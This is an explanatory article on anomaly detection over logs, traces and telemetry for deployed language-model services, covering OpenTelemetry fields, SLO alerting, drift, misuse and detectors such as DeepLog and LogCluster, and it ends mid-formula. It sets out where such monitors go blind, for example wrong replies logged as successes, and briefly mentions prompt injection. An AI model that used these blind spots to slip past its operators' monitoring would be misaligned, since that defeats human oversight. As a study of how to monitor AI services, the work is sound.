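# Log and telemetry anomaly detection for spotting behavioural drift and misuse in deployed language-model services

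## What operators record, and what normal behaviour, drift and misuse mean

Anomaly detection on logs and telemetry means learning what a computer system's data look like when it works properly, then flagging departures from that pattern. Telemetry is the data a service emits about itself, such as how many requests arrived, how long each took and which ended in an error. Engineers developed these methods for databases, supercomputers and networks, where correct behaviour is fairly well specified. A language-model service, such as a chatbot or a model that other companies call from their own products, emits the same kinds of data. But its users want open-ended text, and that text can be faulty without affecting any of these measurements. How much the older methods can still detect depends on what the operator records and what "normal" means for such a service.

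Much of the practice comes from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large services. In Google's *Introduction* to the subject, its founder describes it as what happens when a software engineer designs an operations team. Google attributes about 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so its engineers release changes gradually and try to roll them back quickly when problems appear. The research firm Gartner introduced the newer term AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations, in 2016. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses it for machine learning that analyses operational data to detect, diagnose and resolve faults.

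These traditions do not fully agree. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says that Google's engineers avoid "magic" systems that try to learn their own thresholds, and that they want any rule that pages a person to be simple and to represent a clear failure. Log anomaly detection belongs to the AIOps tradition. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, describes a common pipeline that cuts logs into sessions or time windows, encodes each one, and computes a score or label for how abnormal it is. In practice the method is usually reactive, meaning that it flags an abnormal state in existing logs without necessarily predicting a failure.

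### One request and its records

A fictional kitchenware shop uses a language model with access to its systems as a customer-service assistant. A customer writes that a kettle has stopped working after 40 days and asks whether the shop will take it back. The assistant calls a tool that looks up the order, then politely replies that returns close after 30 days, so the shop cannot help. This is wrong, because the shop accepts faulty goods for 60 days, but the customer has no easy way of telling.

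A log is a record of events, typically one line of text for each. The shop's server might write:

`2026-12-01 10:14:07 INFO chat request 7f3a completed status 200 in 2140 ms`

Status 200 means that a web request succeeded. Log-analysis software usually begins by reducing such a line to its log template, which keeps the constant text and replaces the varying values with placeholders. Here the template is `chat request <*> completed status <*> in <*> ms`. For older systems, the template keeps most of the important information. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hardware message whose template, "instruction cache parity error corrected", identifies the fault. The shop's template, however, is the same for every completed chat, whatever the assistant wrote.

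Metrics are numerical measurements of a system over time. Google's engineers recommend four above all others: latency, traffic, errors, and saturation, which is how full the system is. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names and formats for telemetry, defines further metrics for language models in its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*. These cover the duration of model calls, the wait for the first piece of output, and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Software stores durations and token counts as histograms, which count the calls that fall within each range. If the model took 1.4 seconds and 58 tokens to write the kettle reply, the metrics record only one more call between 1.28 and 2.56 seconds and one more between 16 and 64 tokens.

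A trace is the linked record of every step in serving one request, such as model calls and tool calls. Each step is called a span. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure for agents, which are models that choose their own next steps. The agent's span is the parent, and the model calls and tool calls it triggers are the children. The kettle request would have a parent with three children: a model call that ended in a request for the order tool, the order look-up, and a model call that wrote the reply. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out what each span can hold.

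| Record | Fields without content | Fields with content, off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | operation; provider; model requested and model that answered; conversation and response identifiers; error type; output type; number of answers requested; settings such as temperature, seed and token limit; tokens in, out and cached; reason the output stopped; server address and port | system instructions; input messages; output messages; tool definitions |
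| Tool call | tool name, type and description; call identifier; error type | arguments; result |
| Document retrieval | data source; provider; model; number of results requested; error type; server address and port | query text; documents found |
| Metrics | token counts; durations; time to first output; time per piece of output | none |

OpenTelemetry leaves content out because prompts and outputs are bulky and often hold personal information, and because people allowed to see a server's error rate are not always allowed to read its users' messages. An operator can leave content out, store it on the spans (which OpenTelemetry suggests for settings such as test environments), or keep it in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. The formats are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them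 to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

A correct reply about the kettle would have differed from the wrong one by about a dozen words. Every field in the table's middle column could be the same for both, apart from a small difference in token counts. A content log, which stores the prompts and outputs themselves, gives the shop a record of the wrong sentence, but nothing marks it as false. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define an evaluation event that can record this, with a score, an explanation and a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". A person or another program has to read the reply and supply the label.

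### What a threshold alert counts

The standard alarm in site reliability engineering is based on a service-level objective, a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the operator tolerates. Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), this allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. Google Cloud calculates the budget in requests instead, multiplying the number of eligible requests by one minus the objective. A service with a million eligible requests a month can therefore fail a thousand of them.

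Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alarms based on the burn rate, the speed at which failures use up the error budget. A steady failure rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1 and uses the whole budget in 30 days. The paper recommends starting with an alarm that pages an engineer when 2% of the budget is used in one hour. Since 30 days have 720 hours, this is a burn rate of 14.4 (2% of 720), or a failure rate of 1.44% over the hour. In a complete outage, the hourly average passes 1.44% after about 52 seconds. Google also requires the failure rate over the last five minutes to exceed this threshold, so that the alarm stops soon after the failures do. It adds slower alarms over six hours and three days for faults that use up the budget gradually.

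Real monitors can be cruder. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Microsoft monitor that opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes.

Either kind of rule needs a definition of failure, and the usual definition misclassifies the kettle reply. The server returned status 200 in about two seconds, so the request counts as a success and uses none of the budget. Suppose the assistant misstates the returns policy in 3% of its conversations. If the shop could count those as failures, the burn rate would be 30 and the month's budget would last one day. Because they are counted as successes, the dashboard stays green for as long as the fault lasts.

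Google's engineers count a success code "coupled with the wrong content" as an error, and they note that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Such a test is easy to write for an ordinary web page, because someone knows what the page should contain. But an assistant answers whatever customers ask, so nobody can write down the right content in advance for more than a small set of questions.

### Behavioural drift and input shift

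Operators therefore look for change instead, assuming that a service which was acceptable last week and behaves the same way today is probably still acceptable. If x is what a user sends and y is what the service returns, the service's behaviour is the distribution P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same x can lead to many different y, and two different answers to the same question do not by themselves show that the behaviour has changed.

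Behavioural drift is a change in P(y | x). Input shift is a change in P(x), the mix of what users send, while P(y | x) stays as it was. What belongs to x matters a good deal. It covers the user's side only. The operator's instructions to the model, the software around it and the model itself are all parts of the service, so if someone at the shop edits the instructions and the replies change, that is behavioural drift even though nobody touched the model. (Pathak and colleagues use "drift" in another sense, for a single run in which an agent picks an irrelevant tool or an irrelevant next agent. Where such a run misses its goal without an error, a crash or unusual delay, the term for it is a silent failure.)

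An operator who only watches live traffic observes neither distribution alone. Outputs arrive in the proportions

P(y) = Σₓ P(y | x) × P(x)

which is to say: for each input, take the chance that it leads to this output, multiply by how often users send that input, and add up over all inputs. A change in P(y) can come from either factor.

The overall handover rate can rise by the same amount whether the assistant changes or only the mix of customers' questions does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of questions to the shop are about deliveries and 20% are about refunds, and that the assistant hands 5% of delivery questions and 30% of refund questions to human staff. The overall handover rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If a bad batch of kettles pushes refund questions up to 40% of the total one week, the rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. If the mix stays the same but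 the assistant starts handing over 55% of refund questions, the rate also rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15%.

Changes in the factors can also cancel out. If refund questions rise to 40% of the total in the same week that the assistant starts handing over only 17.5% of them, the overall share stays at exactly 10%. An alarm on the handover rate would not go off, even though refund customers were being treated quite differently.

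A content log keeps each output next to its input, so the shop can sort conversations into deliveries and refunds and compare each group over time. But in open-ended use the exact same input seldom comes twice, so the operator can only compare groups of inputs, and the mix of inputs within each group can change too. For example, "refunds" in December may include more broken gifts than "refunds" in June. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each. Without a content log, the operator has only the telemetry, which records some properties of the output y, such as its length, and cannot detect drift that leaves those properties unchanged.

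A fixed-prompt test avoids the sum by holding x constant. The operator or an outsider sends the same prompt repeatedly and tests whether the distribution of answers has changed. Because the tester controls P(x), any change in the answers beyond what chance explains must come from the service. The method resembles what Google calls black-box monitoring, which tests a system from outside as a user would see it, and the artificial traffic that Google recommends for services with too few real requests to measure. Google's caveats about artificial traffic also apply here. Artificial requests can cover only a small portion of the kinds of request that users make, and if a fault doesn't affect them, their success can mask the failures of real users.

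### Misuse

Misuse is use of a service that breaks its rules, by its account holders or by people with stolen access. Unlike drift, it has no definition in terms of probabilities. The assistant may respond to a forbidden request exactly as it would have a year ago, so P(y | x) need not change, and one abusive account among a million barely changes P(x). Whether a request is misuse can also depend on facts outside the text, such as who sent it. A request for ways to break into a web server may be routine from a firm that tests its own machines but a violation from someone else, and an innocent prompt is misuse if the sender stole the account.

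What an operator can detect depends on which fields it logs. Splunk's *LLM Security*, a blog post from a company that sells log-analysis software, describes a simple chat application that logged every prompt and response, along with token use and latency. Splunk's researchers judged that the prompts and responses alone were enough to address five of the ten threats on a well-known industry list, including prompt injection, in which an attacker slips the model instructions through its input. To detect attempts to exhaust the service's resources, they looked for users with unusual token consumption. These methods worked in a laboratory, and the researchers call the work "still theoretical". Still, it seems right that operators can detect excessive use from ordinary telemetry but mostly need the text to detect abuse that depends on what the prompts or responses say.

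### How to score a detector

A detector for any of these things can miss bad cases or flag normal ones, and the usual measures weigh these mistakes differently. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations break the shop's rules, and that a detector flags 180 conversations, 80 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of bad cases that it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, is 80 out of 180, or 44%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases that it flags, is 100 out of 9,900, or about 1%. Because normal conversations far outnumber bad ones, even this low rate makes more than half the alarms false.

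Many detectors give each case a score and leave the operator to choose the cut-off. Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for these detectors, which is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the cut-off, but this also means an operator cannot work out from it alone how many false alarms to expect on a given day.

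Google applies precision and recall to alarms rather than single cases. Precision is the share of alarms that concerned a significant event, and recall is the share of significant events that raised an alarm. Google also measures detection time, which may matter most for gradual drift, because a fault caught after six weeks has already reached most of the people it would affect.

### Six assumptions

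Methods that learn normal behaviour from telemetry and flag departures from it, or that classify failures by their telemetry, rest on six main assumptions. Some of these are doubtful even for ordinary software.

1. Events come from a small, fixed vocabulary. Many studies treat the set of log events as "fixed and known", according to *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* (2020), although later work found that real logs often contain events nobody had seen before. *MoniLog* (2023) names this the closed-world assumption and observes that it fails wherever developers release code continuously, since any release may add, delete or reword a log statement. An assistant's replies are much further from a fixed vocabulary. Many of them will never recur word for word.

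2. Normal behaviour is stable over time. *OMLog* (2024) offers a measurement on BGL, a public set of supercomputer logs. With the logs cut into batches of 100 samples, 62.1% of batches showed no shift in distribution from the batch before; with batches of 200, the figure was 50%. That is moderate stability, and since each comparison reaches back only one batch, slow change could accumulate without showing. Instability is costly, too. In experiments with artificially altered logs, *LLM meets ML* (2024) found that unsupervised and semi-supervised detectors, which learn with few or no labelled anomalies, lost both precision and recall as the alterations increased. Supervised detectors mostly held up on one of the two datasets, but they need labelled examples of the fault.

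3. Past data sample normal behaviour well. Public log collections usually run to more than 10 million lines, while a new business service may have very little history, as *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) points out. A popular assistant has the opposite problem. It has plenty of history, and tomorrow's customers will still ask things that appear nowhere in it.

4. Faults leave marks in the recorded fields. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* gives a borderline case: a program opens a file and never closes it, and the log has no error line, only an ending that comes too soon. A detector that has learned the usual sequence can still notice the missing event. The kettle conversation has no missing event.

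5. What is rare is bad. Google's engineers reject this for pagers. Outside narrow security audits, they write, nobody should trigger an alert just because "something seems a bit weird". A customer who writes to the shop in Welsh is rare and harmless. A wrong returns policy that the assistant repeats to everyone who asks is common, and after a few weeks it is part of the data from which a detector learns what is normal.

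6. Reports with one cause look alike. Engineers group reports of the same fault by a failure signature, a recurring pattern in the telemetry. The Microsoft monitor that Chen and colleagues reproduce lists its failures this way, with 52 failed calls to one service under one message and 13 timeouts under another. Customers whom the assistant misled about returns share no such message. One complains about a refund, another about a useless chatbot, and a third buys the next kettle somewhere else.

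## Hadoop logs and DeepLog: predicting the next event

Hadoop is free software for storing and processing large datasets across many machines. Its file system, HDFS, splits files into blocks, and the machines log most of what they do with each block, such as receiving it, serving it to a reader or deleting it. Healthy blocks mostly go through similar steps in a similar order. A program can learn this order from past logs and flag any block whose events don't follow it.

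*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential detector that works by predicting the next log event. The paper compares a log to a language with a small vocabulary and strict grammar, because the program that produces the log has fixed print statements. The usual assumptions of anomaly detection hold about as well for Hadoop logs as they do anywhere, so these logs show what the method can do before it is applied to a chatbot.

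### Turning messages into templates

Here are three messages in the format that HDFS uses, with invented block numbers and addresses:

```
Receiving block blk_71 src: /10.0.0.5:4021 dest: /10.0.0.9:4010
PacketResponder 0 for block blk_82 terminating
Received block blk_71 of size 52000 from /10.0.0.5
```

A parser has to work out which words are constant. The template of the last line, for example, is `Received block <*> of size <*> from <*>`. Engineers can write rules for this by hand, but developers of a large system may add hundreds of logging statements a month. He, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Drain*, automated the job with a parser that needs no source code and handles messages one at a time. Drain passes each message through a tree of fixed depth:

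1. Simple search patterns, which the user supplies, strip out obvious variables such as block numbers and network addresses.
2. Drain counts the words in the message (anything between spaces) and follows the branch for that length, on the assumption that messages with the same template usually have the same length.
3. It then follows the branch for the first word, or the first few, because most messages begin with constant text. Words that contain digits share a single wildcard branch. Otherwise "120 bytes received" and "121 bytes received" would each get their own.
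4. The branch ends in a short list of templates. Drain compares the message with each one, position by position, and calculates the share of positions that match. If the best share reaches a threshold, the message joins that template's group. If not, the message becomes a new template.
5. When a message joins a group, Drain replaces any word that differs from the template with a wildcard.

Suppose Drain has seen only "Receive from node 4", and "Receive from node 7" arrives. Both messages have four words and start with "Receive", and they match in three of four positions, a similarity of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, Drain merges them into `Receive from node <*>`. The HDFS dataset has more than 11 million messages but only 29 templates.

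The detector then groups the events. Most HDFS messages include a block ID, so it can collect all the events for one block into a session, even when the machines handled several blocks at the same time. A session has about 19 events on average. If a log has no such identifier, researchers split it into windows of a fixed duration or a fixed number of messages.

### Predicting the next event

DeepLog uses a long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier items. It trains only on normal sessions. Each training example pairs h consecutive events, the input, with the event that followed, the target. With h = 3, the event sequence 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 yields three training examples: (22, 5, 11) → 9, (5, 11, 9) → 11 and (11, 9, 11) → 26.

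Once trained, the network gives every template a probability of coming next. DeepLog accepts the next event if its template is among the g most likely, and flags it otherwise. If it flags even one event, it labels the whole session abnormal.

The following probabilities are invented, for a file system with six events:

| Next event | Probability after "receive, store, serve" | Probability after "store, serve, delete" |
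|---|---|---|
| serve | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| delete | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| receive | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| write error | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| store | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| confirm deletion | 0.004 | 0.98 |

With g = 2, DeepLog accepts "serve" or "delete" after the first history and flags everything else. But "receive" follows this history 6% of the time in normal operation, so DeepLog would raise a false alarm each time. Setting g = 3 fixes this, but DeepLog then also accepts "serve" after the second history, even though the network gives it a probability of only 0.5% and serving a block after deleting it is probably a real fault. This happens because the rule uses only rank, with the same g whether many events are plausible or only one is.

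For HDFS, Du and colleagues chose h = 10 and g = 9, so DeepLog accepts any of the 9 most likely templates out of 29. Accepting this many limits false alarms. With g = 5, DeepLog missed only one anomalous session, and 99.8% of normal events were among its top five predictions. But at 19 events per block, the other 0.2% could lead DeepLog to flag up to 4% of normal blocks, which is more than the share of blocks that are anomalous.

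Some faults leave the order of events intact. DeepLog therefore trains a separate neural network for each template on the values that the parser removed and the time since the previous message. This network predicts the next set of values from recent ones. DeepLog measures its errors on normal data held back from training, fits a bell curve to them, and flags a message whose error falls outside a chosen range of the curve, such as 99%. Du and colleagues tested this by slowing a cloud system's network at two moments while the system was creating virtual machines. DeepLog flagged both slowdowns, partly because the message "Took * seconds to build instance" contained unusually large values.

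### High scores on two datasets

The HDFS dataset contains 11,175,629 log messages about 575,061 blocks, collected from more than 200 rented Amazon machines. Hadoop experts labelled 16,838 of those blocks (2.93%) as anomalous. Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal blocks from the first 100,000 messages. DeepLog then raised false alarms on 833 of 553,366 normal blocks (about 0.15%) and missed 619 anomalous blocks.

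Papers in this field usually report the F-measure, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). DeepLog scored 0.96. Later detectors scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the same data, which made the problem look nearly solved.

HDFS may be an easy dataset, though. Du and colleagues also tried a table of how often each event follows each other event, with no neural network, and it achieved an F-measure of 0.94.

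The BGL dataset, from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, is harder. Engineers labelled 348,460 of its 4,747,963 messages (7.34%) as anomalous, and many of its 376 templates appear only in certain periods. After training on the first 10% of the log, DeepLog flagged every anomaly but had a precision of 0.16. When Du and colleagues simulated a user who reported every false alarm, so that DeepLog could update its network each time, precision rose to 0.88. The method can therefore adapt, but few operators have someone available to report every false alarm.

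### The 2022 re-evaluation

In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) retested five detectors on the HDFS and BGL datasets and on logs from two more supercomputers, Spirit and Thunderbird. DeepLog and a successor, LogAnomaly, predict the next event, while the other three classify whole sequences. PLELog trains on sequences known to be normal and on the rest using labels it estimates itself. LogRobust and a convolutional neural network (CNN) need both normal and anomalous sequences to be labelled.

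Some earlier studies had cut a log into windows and shuffled them before choosing which to train on. This lets a detector learn from events that happened after the ones it will face in the test, which no operator can do. Le and Zhang compared shuffling with a chronological split, in which the detector trains on the first 80% of the log and faces the last 20%. With one-hour windows, the F-measures changed as follows:

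| Detector | BGL, shuffled → chronological | Spirit, shuffled → chronological | Thunderbird, shuffled → chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 → 0.426 | 0.929 → 0.609 | 0.369 → 0.333 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 → 0.483 | 0.937 → 0.609 | 0.371 → 0.371 |
| PLELog | 0.949 → 0.744 | 0.965 → 0.841 | 0.414 → 0.400 |
| LogRobust | 0.981 → 0.967 | 0.986 → 0.949 | 0.941 → 0.947 |
| CNN | 0.978 → 0.908 | 1.000 → 0.993 | 0.933 → 0.941 |

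In the chronological BGL test, DeepLog still found 98.8% of the anomalous windows but also flagged 56% of the normal ones, largely because it treats any template missing from its training data as an anomaly. The two detectors trained on labelled anomalies performed much better. The Thunderbird column is weaker evidence because its chronological test had only 40 windows, all of which DeepLog flagged.

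Le and Zhang say they left HDFS out of this comparison because it has no timestamps, but the raw HDFS message that He and colleagues print has one. Du and colleagues trained on the earliest HDFS messages, so shuffling cannot explain DeepLog's original score.

A detector can have a high F-measure and still raise many false alarms. On shuffled Spirit data, DeepLog scored 0.929 while flagging 61% of normal windows. This is possible because about 81% of Spirit's hourly windows contain an anomaly, so a detector that flagged every window would score about 0.90. Le and Zhang recommend also reporting the share of normal cases that a detector does not flag.

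The choice of window mattered too. On BGL, LogAnomaly's F-measure fell from 0.483 with one-hour windows to 0.239 with windows of 20 messages, and LogRobust's fell from 0.967 to 0.753. When Le and Zhang grouped BGL messages by machine, DeepLog reached 0.998. They credit the grouping, but their dataset summary lists these sessions as randomly split, so some of the gain may again come from training on later events.

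Rare anomalies were harder to detect. Le and Zhang removed sequences to vary the share of anomalies from 15% down to 0.1%, which is probably closer to the share in a real service. DeepLog's F-measure on HDFS fell from 0.978 to 0.640, and LogRobust's on BGL fell from 0.868 to 0.627.

Detectors that learn from labels were also very sensitive to wrong labels. With 1% of the HDFS training labels wrong, LogRobust's F-measure dropped by 37.2% and the CNN's by 36.2%. With 10% wrong, they scored 0.161 and 0.263 respectively. LogAnomaly, which doesn't learn from labelled anomalies, dropped only from 0.915 to 0.897 when 1% of the data was mislabelled. One reason for the large drops is that HDFS contains many identical sequences, so one wrong label can contradict many correct ones. This is a concern for operators training a classifier on labelled chatbot replies, since two people judging replies would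 probably disagree more than 1% of the time.

### Logs that change between versions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, compared versions 1.0 and 8.0 of a single Microsoft service and found that 30.3% of the 2,763 log templates in the later version had changed. Le and Zhang quote this finding more broadly, as 30.3% of logs having changed in the latest version of Microsoft's online services.

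In their comparison of two days of logs, about a month apart, more than 90% of the sequences were new, and 84.2% of the new ones differed because developers had added one message, "Setting OCSSession as *". This harmless change altered at least three-quarters of all sequences. Drain also added noise by misparsing 18.6% of a sample of the service's messages.

LogAnomaly and LogRobust are both designed to handle such changes by using the meaning of each template. *LogAnomaly* (Meng and colleagues, 2019) represents the words of each template as numbers, so that the detector can match a reworded message to the most similar known template and avoid a false alarm. It also learns the normal order and frequency of events. LogRobust turns each template into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and trains its classifier on sequences of these embeddings.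 When Zhang, Xu and colleagues raised the share of altered HDFS data from 5% to 20%, LogRobust's F-measure fell only from 0.96 to 0.89.

Artificial alterations may be milder than real upgrades. *LLM meets ML* (2025) includes a test on Spark, a data-processing program whose developers modified 24% of its logging statements between versions 2 and 3. The researchers trained the detectors on Spark 2 logs and removed any test sequence that also appeared in the training data. DeepLog scored 0.475 on further Spark 2 logs and 0.122 on Spark 3. The researchers' own detector, FlexLog, scored 0.984 on Spark 2 and 0.892 on Spark 3. It combines conventional classifiers with a language model that they trained further on labelled logs.

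FlexLog is clearly the better detector, but it needed labelled anomalies to learn from, and it missed about 3% of anomalies before the upgrade and almost 20% after it. The same study gives further reason to doubt the old HDFS scores. Even with 5% of the HDFS test sequences altered, 93% of the test set duplicated training data. On unaltered HDFS data without duplicates, DeepLog scored 0.814.

### The same steps on a language-model gateway

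A gateway is a program that passes requests from a company's applications to language models and logs the traffic. Suppose the kitchenware shop's gateway writes these lines about the broken kettle, with the timestamps left out and the reply shortened:

```
model call 7f3a attempt 1 status 200 output tokens 21
tool lookup_order call 7f3a status ok
model call 7f3a attempt 1 status 200 output tokens 58
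reply 7f3a text "Returns close 30 days after purchase."
```

The identifier 7f3a serves the same purpose as the HDFS block number, so grouping is easy. Parsing is harder because someone has to decide how to treat the quoted text.

One option is to treat the reply's text as a parameter. The last template is then `reply <*> text <*>`, and every chat in which the assistant looks up an order becomes the same four events: model call, tool call, model call, reply. DeepLog would learn that a reply normally follows the other three events and would accept it whatever its wording. DeepLog's second set of networks would not help much, since they predict numerical values such as sizes and delays.

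The other option is to let Drain parse the text as part of the event. Drain assumes that messages of one type have the same length and start with the same words, and neither is true of replies. For example, a correct answer from another conversation, "Faulty goods have 60 days' cover," has as many words as the wrong one, but the two log lines match in only two of nine positions ("reply" and "text"), so Drain would create a new template. The same would happen for almost every reply. DeepLog's network has one output for each template in its training data, so it cannot assign any probability to a new one, and DeepLog would flag almost every conversation.

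Drain would sometimes merge two different replies, which can be worse. The lines for "Returns close 30 days after purchase." and "Returns close 60 days after purchase." match in seven of nine positions. With a threshold of 0.5, Drain would combine them into `reply <*> text "Returns close <*> days after purchase."` The second wildcard replaces the number of days, which is the only difference between the right answer and the wrong one.

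Much remains visible under the first option. If a model call fails and the gateway retries it, the session has an extra event, and the status code records the error. DeepLog's value networks could flag a reply of 600 tokens where 58 is typical, or a call that takes ten times as long as usual. They would be less likely to flag replies that grow slightly longer each week, because they predict each value from recent ones, which would have grown too.

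Tool names are also informative if the parser keeps them. A line for a tool called `issue_refund` would match the `lookup_order` line in four of six positions. If Drain's tree branched only on the first word, Drain would merge the two lines and lose the tool name. If the tree also branched on the second word, the lines would stay separate, and DeepLog could then flag an assistant that issued a refund without looking up the order. Detectors trained on agent traces use operational fields of this kind. All these signals can reveal a fault only if it changes what the assistant does or how long it takes, not just what it writes.

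### Replacing templates with embeddings or language models

Much recent research tries to get around the limits of templates by having detectors read the log text itself. *LLM4Log* found 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to logs, with about two-thirds of the work on parsing and anomaly detection. It still lists changing logs and rare events as open problems, along with cost, privacy and hallucination.

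Embeddings solve the vocabulary problem by giving similar vectors to differently worded replies about the same policy, so a detector need not treat each new sentence as a new event. But the operator still has to choose the baseline for judging anomalies.

The usual baseline for comparison is past traffic. "Returns close 30 days after purchase" and "Returns close 60 days after purchase" are likely to have similar embeddings, since they differ by one number. A detector sensitive enough to separate them would probably flag many harmless differences too. If customers start asking about a new product, correct replies will differ from past ones. Retraining on recent traffic would fix that, but the detector would also learn to treat any mistakes the assistant had been repeating as normal.

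Another approach is to learn what abnormal log messages look like across many systems. In *Leveraging Log Instructions in Log-based Anomaly Detection*, Bogatinovski, Madjarov and colleagues (2022) collected more than 100,000 logging statements from over 1,000 public software projects. They treated statements that developers had marked "info" as normal and those marked "error", "critical" or "fatal" as abnormal. They trained their detector, ADLILog, on the wording of these statements before giving it any data from the system it would monitor, and it needed neither templates nor labelled anomalies from that system. On two standard datasets, its F-measure was 5–24% higher than those of the supervised detectors they compared it with.

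This works because developers write words like "failure" when something fails. At least half of the phrases that Bogatinovski and colleagues analysed appeared in only one of the two groups. Chatbots don't use special words when they make mistakes. The wrong answer about the kettle is calm and polite, and a correct answer about an oven that displays "fatal error" would look alarming.

A language model can also judge log sequences directly, but running one over a whole log is expensive. *KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each sequence into short segments according to the component involved, its action and the outcome. It uses simple pattern matching to accept segments already seen in normal operation, and a language model to judge the rest. On three public datasets and one from ByteDance, KRONE achieved an F-measure of 0.928, compared with 0.828 for earlier methods. The number of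 cases the language model handled was only 1.1–3.3% of the number in the test data. Ma, Liu and colleagues also note that most detectors trained without labelled anomalies still use a rule like DeepLog's, which checks whether the next event is among the most likely.

So KRONE still relies on normal behaviour being stable, which lets pattern matching accept most segments without the language model. In the shop's replies, pattern matching would recognise very few segments, and the language model would have to judge nearly all of them. A small shop might be able to afford that. If the model could only compare replies with earlier conversations, it could classify a 30-day deadline as typical. If it had the returns policy, it could catch the mistake the first time it happened, without any earlier conversations. But checking replies against a written rule is no longer anomaly detection, and it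 can only catch mistakes about matters for which the shop has written a rule and kept it up to date.

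## Grouping failures by signature: crash reports, cloud logs and conversations

An operator who cannot write a rule for every mistake can still sort failure reports into groups and start with the largest. This requires a failure signature that reports share when they have the same cause, and only then. Program crashes come fairly close to meeting both conditions because a crash happens at a particular place in the code. Complaints about a chatbot often meet neither. Grouping conversations by meaning can bring together some complaints with the same cause, but it does little to separate those with different causes.

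### Windows Error Reporting

When a Windows program crashes, the computer can send Microsoft an error report. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the system that receives these reports. The system covered about a billion computers and had collected billions of reports in ten years. It sorts the reports into "buckets", ideally so that each bucket holds all the reports of one bug and no others.

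Sorting starts on the user's computer, which builds a label from the program's name and version, the module (component) that failed, and the position of the crashing instruction within that module (the offset). Over 90% of reports go no further than this label, because Microsoft already has enough data about the error. For the rest, Microsoft's servers request more data, usually starting with a small extract of the computer's memory, and apply about 500 further rules. The most important rules examine the stack, the chain of functions running at the time of the crash, and rank each function by how likely it is to be at fault. A function that only copies memory gets the lowest rank, so the crash is blamed on the function that called it.

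Bucketing rules can split or merge buckets. Windows XP could not detect what a frozen program was waiting for, so every freeze in one version of a program went into the same bucket, whatever the cause. A later feature traced the chain of waiting back to its start, which let Microsoft separate the causes. In Office, failures of the same internal check could land in different buckets, because code moves between versions and its offset changes. Office developers gave each check a permanent tag to keep its failures in one bucket.

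Glerum and colleagues estimated how often reports of a single bug ended up in several buckets during an internal trial of Office 2010:

| Program | Total | Reports alone in a bucket | Reports outside their bug's main bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 36.8% | 6.2% | 30.6% |
| Word | 28.1% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| Excel | 21.6% | 4.4% | 17.2% |
| Outlook | 17.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

These totals are upper limits. They count every lone report as misplaced because, in Microsoft's experience, real bugs always occur more than once. Putting two bugs in one bucket was a much less common error. When Microsoft improves its rules, it re-sorts old crashes of the core operating system, and this never moved more than 4% of them in any month. Microsoft can re-sort them only because it keeps the memory extracts for six months, whereas a chatbot operator who deletes conversations after a week could not regroup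 them later.

Imperfect sorting still worked well, partly because a few bugs cause most crashes. The busiest 0.2% of Excel's buckets held a quarter of its reports. Programmers used the system to find and fix 5,000 bugs in test releases of Windows Vista, after other tools had already found more than 100,000. They were also 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug that the system reported than one that a person reported. Glerum and colleagues explain that the automatic reports record the program's internal state, while people describe outward symptoms; complaints about a chatbot also describe symptoms.

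Grouped reports can also point to a cause that no single report reveals. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes that seemed to come from a part of Windows. But 96% of the affected computers had the same outside company's driver installed, far more than its market share would predict, and that company then found the bug in its code. A chatbot operator could make the same comparison if its telemetry records which model version answered. If one version handles 30% of conversations but accounts for 90% of complaints, that version is the obvious place to look.

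### Weighted log events in LogCluster

A fault in an online service may not crash anything, so there may be no offset to use as a label. Engineers often search the logs for words such as "error" instead. *Log Clustering based Problem Identification for Online Service Systems* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced LogCluster, which groups whole sequences of log events and shows engineers one example from each group.

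LogCluster first reduces messages to templates, much as DeepLog does. It then gives more weight to events that are rare or that never occur in laboratory tests. Rosenberg and Moonen (2018), in *On the Use of Automated Log Clustering to Support Effort Reduction*, give the formula for the weight of an event e:

w(e) = 0.5 × c(e) + 0.5 × S(log(N / n))

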